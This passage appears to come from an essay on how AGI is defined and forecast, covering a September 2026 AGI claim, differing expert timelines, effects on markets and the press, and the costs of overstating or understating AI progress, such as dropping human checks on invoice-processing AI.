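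An assistant with a fixed list of skills is like the case where 90% of work is automated, while one that can learn anything moves the economy towards 100%. This is the best economic argument for caring whether a system is really general. Workers might do well for years as AI improves and then lose nearly everything they had gained, so past wages would be a poor predictor of that loss.

However, the argument applies only to a very demanding definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at "most" economically valuable work, which leaves plenty for people to do. Other definitions exclude physical work. Korinek and Suh also show that wages can keep rising forever if there is always enough work too complex for machines. But wages can also fall long before AI can do everything, as the second row of the table shows.

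A collective of specialist AIs could affect workers in the same way as a single general learner. Suppose a developer can train a new specialist for any task in two weeks, while a clerk needs a year to retrain. The collective would never cover every task, but it would take on new ones faster than the clerk could learn them. For workers, how quickly and cheaply AI spreads to new tasks matters more than whether it does so by learning or by adding specialists.

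### What people mean by AGI, and when they expect it

Many people seem to expect more of AGI than competence at work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that when people say "AGI" now, they often mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues report that one in five US adults believed in 2023 that some AI was already sentient, and that the median forecast was for sentient AI to arrive in five years. Someone with these expectations would have understood Brockman's welcome to the AGI era very differently from someone who had read OpenAI's charter.

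Experts' forecasts also change with the wording of the question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that researchers imagined rather different things when answering the two questions, which makes both dates hard to rely on.

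Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, now distinguishes two levels of it. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his definitions from an interview with Hannah Fry. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%.

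The table shows his estimates alongside two others, one by Mollick (2026) in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* and one by Demis Hassabis, which Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'*.

| Who | What counts as AGI | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mollick | As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | "Almost" there in November 2026 |
| Legg (minimal) | The cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% chance by 2028 |
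| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years (reported in 2026) |
| Legg (full) | The whole range of human cognition | Three to six years after minimal AGI |

The forecasts disagree less than they seem to because they concern different achievements. Mollick could be right that AI has almost met his definition, and Hassabis could also be right that AGI is at least two years away. Mollick also says his definition leaves out most actual jobs, since using a computer is only one part of them. A 50% chance of Minimal AGI by 2028 does not therefore mean that a worker has a 50% chance of losing their job by then.

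Legg's definitions refer to an "agent". That term could describe a product made of 41 components, but it is harder to apply to an open network, because the network could do everything on his list without anyone being able to identify the agent that did it.

### After the September claims

It is hard to show that the AGI claims of September 2026 moved markets and public opinion. Wu argues that "AGI" has become a resource for shaping the expectations of investors and policymakers. On this view, Jensen Huang mentioned the processors behind Astra to suggest that more processors would produce more intelligence. That is a plausible account of Huang's motives, but not evidence that anyone invested because of the post. A year earlier, Nvidia had already announced its plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.

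Nvidia's share price alone could not show whether the AGI label influenced investors. Those who bought shares in early September may have been impressed by Astra's abilities and not cared what Brockman or Huang called it. Changes in forecasts and opinion polls could also reflect Astra's abilities rather than the label. The claims did not prompt the Sanders–Casar proposal to ban superintelligence, since its sponsors announced it on the day of Brockman's remark and must have prepared it beforehand.

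The effect on press coverage is easier to document. The claims got a lot of attention, but many reporters questioned the label. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) told business readers that Astra's ability to operate ordinary software might matter more to them than the label. Two weeks later, Musser traced how the meaning of the term had shifted. Wu reported that ARC Prize, whose test had produced the most impressive score, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. In late October, EconoTimes still described the broader claim as unverified.

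Researchers could measure the effect of the term "AGI" by describing the same product to two groups and calling it AGI for only one. Markus Langer and colleagues did something similar in 2022 with older terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". In two studies with about 1,000 people in total, the choice of term affected how complex a system seemed and how much people trusted it. "AGI" probably affects trust as well, but these studies do not measure by how much.

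### Expecting too much and too little

Overstating an AI system's abilities does most harm when it leads people to stop checking the system's work. Suppose a firm's assistant misreads 1% of 20,000 invoices a year, and a clerk catches 90% of the errors, so 20 get through. If the finance director hears that the assistant is AGI and moves the clerk to other work, all 200 get through. The label may have encouraged that decision, which an accurate error rate would have prevented.

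Investors face a similar risk. Suppose they would value an AI company at $2 trillion if it could automate most office work and at nothing otherwise. If they think the chance is 20%, the company is worth $400 billion. An announcement that raises their estimate to 50% adds $600 billion, even if it contains no new evidence. Investors may lose that whole gain once they look at how many tasks the product completes. The test in OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft had many faults, but it was based on profit, which investors care about.

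Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI researchers and Todd also expected slower progress than occurred. Those who expected too much were mainly the heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic.

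*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports a less flattering record, with only one of five settled predictions having come true by September. But five is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, such as claims that AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both records could be accurate, because famous people can make wild predictions while most forecasters are too cautious.

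The usual argument for worrying more about understatement is that preparation takes time. A student who begins a three-year course now will finish in late 2029, whereas the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. A government that waits for wages to fall before designing new income support will probably be late. In the blog post *The gathering swarm*, Bank of England staff member Gharbawi adds that general intelligence in a network of agents may develop gradually, so tests of individual agents could miss it. Financial regulators who wait for a laboratory to announce AGI might never get that announcement.

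But overstatement can also do damage that takes years to repair. One failed prediction in the Ledger was that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. If medical schools had stopped training radiologists, hospitals would have been short of them for years, because training one takes about a decade.

The recent record is a good reason to prepare early for faster progress than most people expect, especially where preparation requires little spending or is easy to reverse. A government can design income support without paying it out, and a medical school can teach radiologists to work with AI without closing its radiology course. How far to trust a particular product should depend on its measured error rates rather than on expected progress. For example, a finance director who expects AI to do all the firm's bookkeeping by 2029 still has good reason to keep a clerk checking the invoices in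 2026.
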